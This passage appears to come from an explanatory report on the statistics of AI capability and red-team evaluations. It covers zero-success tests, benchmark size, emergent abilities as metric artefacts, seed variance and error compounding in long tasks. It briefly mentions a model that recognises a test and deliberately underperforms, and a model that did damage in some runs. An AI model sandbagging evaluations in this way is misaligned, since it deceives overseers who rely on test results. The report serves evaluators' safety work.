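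For a model that never succeeds, the ratio reaches 20 after 595 trials. Suppose the developer also gives up when the ratio falls below a lower limit, chosen so that a model with a 0.5% success rate still passes 80% of the time. That model would need about 1,350 trials on average, compared with 1,940 in the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi put the average reduction in trials at up to 40% when the capability is absent. This reduction is relative to tests that tolerate some successes. No test that keeps false passes to 5% can exclude a success rate of 1% with fewer than 299 straight failures.

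Testing more capabilities raises the chance of at least one false pass. If a model were exactly at the threshold on ten independent capabilities, that chance would be 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. Bonferroni's correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of capabilities. With ten capabilities, this raises the number of trials, all failures, needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to 528 for each capability. Simes's correction is less strict and uses the combined strength of the results, but by itself it supports only the claim that at least one of the capabilities is below its threshold.

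A developer that releases a model only when it passes all ten tests doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because a model that has crossed even one threshold has at most a 5% chance of being released. The developer does need the correction if its report presents each pass as a separate finding.

### Why a low success rate may still matter

Someone who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

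$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. To keep that chance to 1%, the success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.001%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 298,000 trials without a success, or roughly 300 test trials for every attempt that attackers might make.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a leading model did damage in 5 of 32 runs of a task and completed it properly in the other 27. A single run would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem, and five runs would have had a 43% chance.

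The formula overstates the risk if the 0.1% is an average over targets of very different difficulty. Suppose a model can always break into one network in a thousand and never into the others. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen network has a 0.1% chance of success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 randomly chosen networks once each has a 63% chance. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves more generally that when attempts tend to succeed or fail together, at least one success is less likely than the formula predicts.

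*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, rather than counting successes. It then uses the pattern of the highest probabilities to forecast what a larger number of queries would produce. These estimates can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-million chance from one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, although both will probably fail when tried once. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, under the assumption that real queries would resemble the test queries.

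### How far one clean result should shift a belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful output in response to test prompts. One is a worrying rate $p$, and the other is half that rate. A clean record on $n$ prompts multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1%, a clean record on AdvBench multiplies its odds by 0.07, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower its probability from 50% to 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the factor is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

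Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in belief that a single result can produce on a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean record shifts belief furthest towards safety. Even a clean record on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

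Kaur's audit of eight test suites found between 250 and 2,100 prompts in each. Seven are large enough for a result with no harmful responses to exclude a harm rate of 1%, but none can exclude 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses on AdvBench 59% of the time. All eight suites are also too small to reliably distinguish two models with harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Their power to detect that difference ranges from 15% to 59%, and 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit covers only the size of the suites, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 safe prompts to test whether models refuse too much.

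Kaur also argues that a clean record can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. With 520 prompts, this holds when the worrying rate is above about 0.13%, but the comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a single harmful output can also be evidence for the lower rate. A worrying rate of 1%, for example, would produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. A single harmful output points towards danger but carries less weight than a clean record only when the worrying rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

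### When trials are not independent

All these calculations treat each trial as independent. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether cutting off a grader's network access would make it reject correct solutions to programming tasks. It rejected none of the 59 solutions that the change could have affected. If the solutions are independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95%. But they came from only 25 tasks, and if the tasks are the independent units, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29%. Neither bound rules out the 3% rate they had set out to test. Ruling that out would take 99 independent trials with no rejections. They also could not evaluate another 13 solutions of the same kind, and counting those as rejections raises the bound for solutions to 27%.

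Long tasks add a further complication because the risk depends on what is lost when an attempt fails. In a test published in 2024, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models each made ten attempts at each of four stages of a task, starting from a prepared position, and failed every time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts a model could make in real use with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing the whole task would stay below 1%, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt.

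The record covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. For a low success rate $p$ at each stage and $B$ attempts, the chance of finishing is roughly $Bp^4$ if the model has to start over, because it needs four successes in a row. If it keeps its progress, the chance is roughly $(Bp)^4/24$, because the successes can be spread across attempts. The developer can't tell from the 40 failures which case applies, so they have to know whether an attacker could save progress between attempts.

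Both figures assume that earlier events never raise the chance of success at a stage above what the test measured. That assumption fails if the model learns from its mistakes, or if success at every stage depends on the same hidden condition. For example, if one campaign in ten starts with instructions that make every stage succeed, and all the others fail at every stage, each stage has a success rate of 10%, but the chance of passing all four is also 10%, not one in 10,000.

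### Tests unlike real use

When a model fails every attempt, the result puts an upper limit on its success rate only for tasks like those tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, so an evaluator might use a multiple-choice test about the process instead. Situations that are rare in testing may also be common in use. Kaur found that the prompts in two harmful-request benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. But those queries were ordinary ones, and attackers' prompts may be closer to the benchmarks.

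Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove when a limited test can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. If the claim is about average performance and the evaluator can draw tasks at random from the situations of interest, a limited test is enough, however the model works inside. Estimating the average in $m$ unrelated situations to within $\varepsilon$ takes a number of trials proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$. If the situations overlap, the evaluator can reuse the same trials for all of them, and the number is at most proportional to

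$$\frac{(1+V)\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. $V$ measures how far the situations differ from the best single mixture of tasks that could stand in for all of them, and it is zero when they are identical.

Failed attempts are weaker evidence for claims about every possible task. Wu and colleagues consider a program that either never fails or fails only on one hidden block of inputs. Testers who never try an input from that block see the same results in both cases. There are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs of 40 binary digits. If the block contains 1,001 of them and its position is random, a tester who tries 270 million inputs has at least a 75% chance of missing it. A dangerous capability that only certain prompts unlock would be just as hard to find.

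The result concerns what a tester can guarantee when they know only that the program is below a certain size. Wu and colleagues give an exception in which the tester knows more. A parity function checks whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If a program is known to compute some parity function, ten random tests have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of missing a wrong one. Nobody has shown that language models have such a convenient structure. Still, a hidden block of 1,001 inputs in a trillion matters little if users' inputs are random, though it matters a great deal if attackers can search for it or share it once found.

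### Can a test answer the charge of weak elicitation?

More trials can't make up for weak elicitation. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic elicit too little from their models and publish too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters.

A positive control helps show whether failed attempts mean that a capability is absent. The developer applies the same procedure to a model known to have the capability and records how often the procedure brings it out. Kaur gives an example in which an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed set would provide when the worrying rate is 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed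 against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would reduce the odds by only a third. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries. According to Kaur, developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rate against them. A control can still mislead if the new model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

Another approach is to make the test easier than the real task. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes testing a model on easier components of the dangerous task and extrapolating from the results. If the model can't complete these even with generous help, poor prompting is less likely to explain its failure at the whole task. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise says that an argument from inability needs a large margin of safety. This was easy to provide for GPT-2, a 2019 model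 that could do very little. *Safety Cases* predicts that the argument will become unavailable as models improve, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities being tested for.

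## Do abilities appear suddenly, or does the scoring make it look so?

A developer whose model fails every attempt at a dangerous task will want to know how much warning to expect before a later model succeeds. If abilities grow gradually, scores should rise over successive models and give some warning. If abilities appear suddenly, one model may fail completely and the next, trained with only slightly more computing power, may succeed. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which of these happens, largely over whether a sudden rise in a score reflects a sudden change in the model.

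### The first curves

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They argue that, as a result, nobody could predict such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. They usually measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

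One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero until training compute reaches about 2 × 10²² operations, where the score rises sharply. The model at that point has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 6.7 billion parameters and about half the compute scores close to zero. Google's LaMDA models make the same jump at about 10²³ operations, five times as much compute.

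Another curve comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer do no better than that, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ do much better. But two of the three model families on this curve, Gopher and Chinchilla, have no model in between. Compute increases about 43-fold across the gap for Gopher and about 66-fold for Chinchilla, so scores that appear to jump could have risen gradually.

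A flat score can also lead people to underestimate a method. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times GPT-3's compute and no major change of architecture. The model size at which an ability appears can also vary. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

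Someone who says that an ability "emerged" may mean that the score jumped, that the underlying ability jumped, or that nobody could have predicted the jump. One of these can be true without the others. All-or-nothing scoring can make the score jump while the ability improves smoothly, and a jump in the ability itself can be predictable, just as water freezes at a known temperature.

### How exact scoring produces a jump

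In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had created many of the reported jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives a point only if every token is right, so the expected score is

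$$p^L$$

For a 10-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.98 lifts the score from 35% to 82%, while the average number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls only from 1 to 0.2. Here are more values for the same answer length.

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match score | Chance that a 100-question test shows zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% | 55% |
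| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | almost 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.2 | 82% | almost 0% |

Each 0.1 increase in $p$ removes one wrong token per answer. The increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a point to the exact-match score, while the increase from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 24 points.

To connect this with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues use the finding that a model's loss falls smoothly as it grows. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. If a model with $N$ parameters has a loss of $(c/N)^a$, where $c$ and $a$ are positive constants, then

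$$p^L = e^{-L\,(c/N)^a}$$

This formula is continuous, but its graph looks much like the published jumps. It also implies that, to reach the same score, a model needs $L^{1/a}$ times as many parameters for an answer of $L$ tokens as for an answer of one. If $a$ is 0.5, a ten-token answer requires a model 100 times as large. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in a real answer are not independent, so they tested whether the formula was still a good guide.

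"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the four GPT-3 models then available, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the exact-match score jumped as model size increased. The jump disappeared when the same answers were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens that need to be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer. Performance then improved smoothly with size. Exact-match scores also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from $p^L$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each token right and $L$ is the number of tokens.

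Both metrics scored the same answers, so the choice of metric must have produced at least part of the jump. The evidence that the ability itself grew smoothly is weaker. There are only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a sudden change within that gap would not have shown up.

The same mechanism can affect newer models. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) tested recent weak and mid-range models on questions whose answers had several fields. The exact score, which required every field to be correct, stayed near zero for all but one model, while a graded score rose smoothly across the models. With only one exception, the result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how common it is.

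### Small tests and apparent zeros

A test with $n$ questions cannot produce a score between 0 and $1/n$. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the test's resolution. Suppose four successive models have true success rates of 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8% and 11%. On a 100-question test, the first will typically get no questions right, the second none or one, the third about 3 and the fourth about 11. A reader would probably conclude that the first two models could not do the task at all, although the second is six times as likely as the first to answer a question correctly.

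Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems to test whether the smaller GPT-3 models' true accuracy was zero. On the larger test, all four models scored above chance, even on exact match, and their scores improved smoothly with model size when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Multiple-choice tests hide early progress even more because a model that knows nothing still scores well above zero. If guessing scores 25%, a model with a true score of 26% is hard to tell from a guesser. The test needs about 7,500 questions for that one-point difference to equal two standard errors. On a test with open answers, where guessing almost never works, a model with a true score of 1% needs only 299 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

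### Benchmarks and vision models

If abilities really jumped, the jumps should appear under any sensible metric. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei's team labelled by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and one that gives a point when the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

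The 92% figure alone is weak evidence that the metrics produce the jumps. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if every jump were real. Tasks that BIG-Bench scores in several ways are more informative, because a real change in ability should appear under more than one metric.

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose answers were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

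Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild images made steadily smaller errors as they grew. When the researchers instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability to rebuild images suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also seemed to improve suddenly if they got credit only for classifying every image in a set correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that a metric created any particular published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

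Wei and colleagues anticipated much of this argument in 2022. They warned that exact match could make gradual improvement look like emergence, and they found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while the usual scores stayed flat. But they did not think the metric fully explained emergence, partly because three tasks still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites four such tasks, including translation between French and English, as a sign that some abilities may be truly emergent.

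But partial credit does not always make a metric smooth. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, compares sequences of up to four words. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer because the answer contains no four-word sequence. In their simulations, BLEU also falls sharply when the error rate per token rises slightly. A jump in BLEU could therefore have the same cause as a jump in exact match. Jason Wei's stronger example, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, is transliterating from the phonetic alphabet. He points out that the loss itself has a large kink on this task, which the choice between exact match and partial credit can't explain.

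Loss can also improve smoothly without progress on the task. Wei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that LaMDA models gave to right and wrong options on three multiple-choice tasks. As the models grew, the average loss fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two curves separated only around the size at which accuracy rose. Below that size, much of the "hidden progress" may have been models becoming less confident in their guesses.

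### Tipping points in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss rather than size. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the text it learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. When they plotted the scores against loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time.

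On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

Du and colleagues then tested whether the scoring had created these tipping points. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous metric, and the tipping point remained. The Brier score did improve earlier, but that improvement is misleading. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

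$$(1-0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

and lower is better. A model that puts all its confidence in one random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 simply by spreading its bets, without learning anything about the subject. Du and colleagues found that their models did no better than 0.75 before the tipping point. A smooth Brier curve, like the one Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA, is therefore evidence of growing ability only where it is better than guessing.

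The result is good evidence against the view that a continuous metric always removes the flat stretch. It is weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the scores rose gradually after the tipping point. Du and colleagues also tried continuous metrics on only two of the four datasets. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning threshold.

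Some of the change at the tipping point may come from models learning the multiple-choice format, which other researchers have found makes MMLU scores jump. But Du's models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a very similar format. Du and colleagues think MMLU scores are slower to improve because the test is harder, which explains the difference between the two tests better than format alone.

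They propose a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) contrasts this finding with Schaeffer's argument, which it reads as a claim about unpredictability, that an ability's emergence was a mirage if another metric makes the ability predictable. On that interpretation, a tipping point is a problem for forecasters only until someone finds it. A developer who knew where it was could watch the loss approach it, but the flat scores beforehand don't show where it is.

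### Identical training, different results

Nearly all these curves have one model at each size, because training a large model many times would cost too much. But a model's parameters start at random values, and it sees the training examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their seeds.

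Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models mostly succeeded, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. By picking different random seeds, the researchers could draw a scaling curve that rose steadily or one that jumped.

Averaging scores across training runs hides the clusters. Suppose that at one size 30% of runs produce a model that scores 90%, and the rest produce a model that scores 5%. The average is 30.5%, a score that no model gets. If 60% of runs succeed at the next size up, the average rises to 56%, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A developer who trains one model at each size may see this jump, although only the share of successful runs changed. In the addition models, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score rose abruptly at a certain size,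 while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

They also checked whether exact scoring had created the clusters. For each answer, they recorded the loss on the token the model predicted worst, which changes continuously as the model's probabilities change. The two clusters remained. This metric still resembles exact match, since one badly predicted token determines the result, so a second experiment with ordinary loss is more convincing.

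That experiment used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models. Training these from scratch many times was impractical, so Zhao and colleagues took the version with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every copy reached that level at 10%.

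The loss on MMLU questions also formed clusters at the 10% mixture. By Hartigan's dip test, a distribution with only one peak would produce a result this uneven less than 0.1% of the time. The loss on the training text had a single smooth peak, so someone watching only that loss would have missed the split. The Qwen clusters differed mostly in whether a copy had relearned to answer in the right format, which is a modest ability. The copies also shared most of their original training, so they were not fully independent.

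Smaller studies report similar splits in other kinds of training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), six of eight runs of one method learned to solve a wide range of equations and averaged 0.83 on the test. The other two stalled. Stalled runs in this study still solved some problems, but at least 85% of those were of the easiest type.

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports that when a model was trained to click in the right places on a screen, about 40% of runs in the hardest setting scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. With only ten runs, the dip test for more than one cluster gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, but a separate comparison of statistical models favoured two clusters. Most of the variation came from the batch of training data and from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. Retesting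 the same trained model added no measurable variation, so an error bar from repeated tests would have been close to zero, even though retraining could have moved the score by 0.7.

Clusters like these also make the formula for the crossing probability, $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, inaccurate for a model that a developer has not trained yet. If 40% of runs score 0.09 and 60% score 0.80, the average is about 0.52 and the standard deviation about 0.35. With a threshold of 0.7, the formula gives a 30% chance that the next run will cross it, but the true chance is about 60%. The formula is based on a normal distribution, in which results near the average are the most likely, but here they almost never happen. Once the developer has trained the model, a test will quickly show which cluster it is in.

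In the addition experiment, the second cluster, of highly successful runs, appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum size needed to learn the task. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a failed run does not show that a model is too small to learn them, because another developer could train a similar model and succeed by chance.

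### What changes inside a model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps during training. They studied Pythia, open language models with checkpoints from throughout training, using ten seeds at each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Their tasks were short prompts, such as one in which a sequence of numbers starts to repeat and the model has to predict the next number.

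They tracked the probability that a model gave to the single correct token. That metric is continuous, and with only one token $p^L$ is just $p$, so the mechanism that Schaeffer and colleagues describe could not have produced a jump. The probability stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000 training steps. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and some of the smaller models never showed it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the repetition task, and larger models learned it sooner on average.

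The leap coincided with a change in attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. In the repetition task, a model has to find where the same number appeared earlier and copy what came after it. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 components from the checkpoint just after a leap and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model mainly lacked the ability to find the relevant tokens.

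This is the most direct evidence that some underlying abilities jump, and it is compatible with a smooth overall loss. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each at its own random moment, the average loss across them can fall steadily. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, that language modelling consists of many discrete skills, and consider it a possible source of real emergence. The evidence is limited, however, because the Pythia models are small, the tasks are single prompts, and a rapid climb within 1,000 steps would look the same as an instant leap.

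Researchers often call sudden changes in ability phase transitions, a term from physics for changes like freezing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's point that a sudden rise in accuracy is not enough to establish a phase transition, so it examines continuous measurements of the models' internal state and reports discontinuities there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses the term more loosely for any qualitative shift, because a capability may appear suddenly while the mechanisms behind it develop gradually.

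Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) gives a clear example of gradual development. When a network learns a parity function over a hidden set of binary digits, its error drops abruptly, but the weights on the digits that matter grow more steadily beforehand. A researcher who knew which weights to watch would have had warning of the drop. In large models, nobody knows which weights matter for, say, planning a cyberattack.

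Experiments with toy tasks and small models show that models can change internally either suddenly or gradually. It is uncertain how often each happens in the largest models, because few people can train those repeatedly or inspect them throughout training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that tests on a partly trained model give limited assurance about the finished one, since a capability may appear with a little more training.

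### If only exact success counts

Wei's main reply to the mirage argument is that people often want exact success. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit is little help in judging whether the model can add. The same reasoning applies to an attacker's program that fails because of one wrong character, since partial credit under a smooth metric would not make it work.

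Windows on Theory gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Suppose the height of each jump varies by about 5 centimetres around the athlete's average. As that average rises from 95 to 105 centimetres, the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from 16% to 84%. A smooth improvement in ability really does produce an abrupt change in results.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that a jump in exact match is unimportant because another metric is smooth. It does not show that the ability itself jumped or that the jump was unpredictable. If $p$ rises steadily and the answer has a known length $L$, a forecaster can calculate when $p^L$ will become large. Wei accepts that a smooth metric would be very useful if it could predict exact success, but as of 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. Windows on Theory gives a reason for doubt: for many real tasks,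 nobody knows beforehand which smaller tasks they consist of, so there is no obvious $p$ or $L$ for the formula.

Exact success is also the wrong standard for some uses. A translation with one wrong word may still be good enough, and its value to the reader may rise smoothly as the edit distance falls. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no studies measuring whether people's judgements of model answers have sharp cutoffs.

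Exact success on a single attempt is too strict a test for attackers who can keep trying until an answer works. The last column of the table for 10-token answers gives the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7, that chance falls from 91% to 6%, so the attacker's chance of at least one success rises from 9% to 94%. Over the same range, the exact-match score rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%. The outcome still changes abruptly, but at a point where a 100-question test would typically show between zero and three correct answers, well before the jump an evaluator would notice on a graph.

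## When does a small gain in capability change what happens in the world?

Whether a jump in a score matters outside the test depends on where the threshold comes from. Some thresholds exist only in a scoring rule. One threshold on Anthropic's kernel task is a 300-fold speed-up, but a program that runs 301 times as fast as the original is hardly more useful than one that runs 299 times as fast. Other thresholds are part of the task itself, so evaluators can't move them. A proof is either valid or invalid, and an intruder either reaches the part of a network that holds the data or doesn't.

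Even in these cases, the line between success and failure can be less sharp than it looks. A mathematician can sometimes repair an invalid proof in an afternoon, and an intruder who never reaches the main target may do damage on the way. But where partial success is worth much less than full success, a small gain in capability can make a large difference to the result.

### Chains of steps

Suppose a task has many steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$, the same arithmetic as in exact-match scoring. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task that the model completes with a target success rate $s$:

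$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.5% reliable has the same chance at about 138 steps. When errors are rare, this task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 100-step task |
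|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |

A gain in single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% is a tenth the size of a gain from 90% to 95%, but it adds ten times as many steps to the length of task a model can complete. Someone who tracks only single-step accuracy will think progress is slowing even when that length is growing as fast as before. But the effect depends on the length of the task. On a ten-step task, the gain from 99% to 99.5% raises the success rate only from 90% to 95%.

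Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models keep going on a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The prompt supplies the plan and all the knowledge, so the model can fail only by making a mistake in carrying out the plan. Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even for the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken about 69 turns.

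Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they also got worse when it had some. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

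The last experiment measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the leading models of 2025, the counts were 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If each addition were an independent step, Claude 4 Sonnet would be 99.95% reliable per step and GPT-5 99.99%. GPT-5 did about five times as many additions as Claude 4 Sonnet, but an evaluator testing single additions would need about 14,000 questions per model for the difference in their reliability to equal two standard errors. A model can do these additions in any order, so the task isn't a strict chain. Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

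### Repairs, shared causes and hard steps

An agent writing software can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault, whereas the chain formula assumes that any error makes the task fail. If the agent repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its rate of unrepaired errors per step is $(1-p)(1-r)$. An agent with 99% accuracy per step that repairs 90% of its errors has a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps, compared with 69 steps if it repairs none. Raising the repair rate to 95% doubles the 693 steps without any change in accuracy per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

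Errors may also share a cause. A model that averages 99% accuracy per step completes a 100-step task 37% of the time if its errors are independent. Suppose instead that it misreads the instructions in one run out of a hundred, gets every step of that run wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. Its average accuracy is still 99%, but it completes 99% of tasks of any length.

Steps differ in difficulty, too. If 99 steps each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the model completes the task 45% of the time. Halving the error rate on all the easy steps raises the completion rate to 48%, while halving it on the hard step raises the completion rate to 68%. To predict whether a small gain will matter, a developer therefore has to know which steps it improves.

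### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, which avoids having to count steps. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

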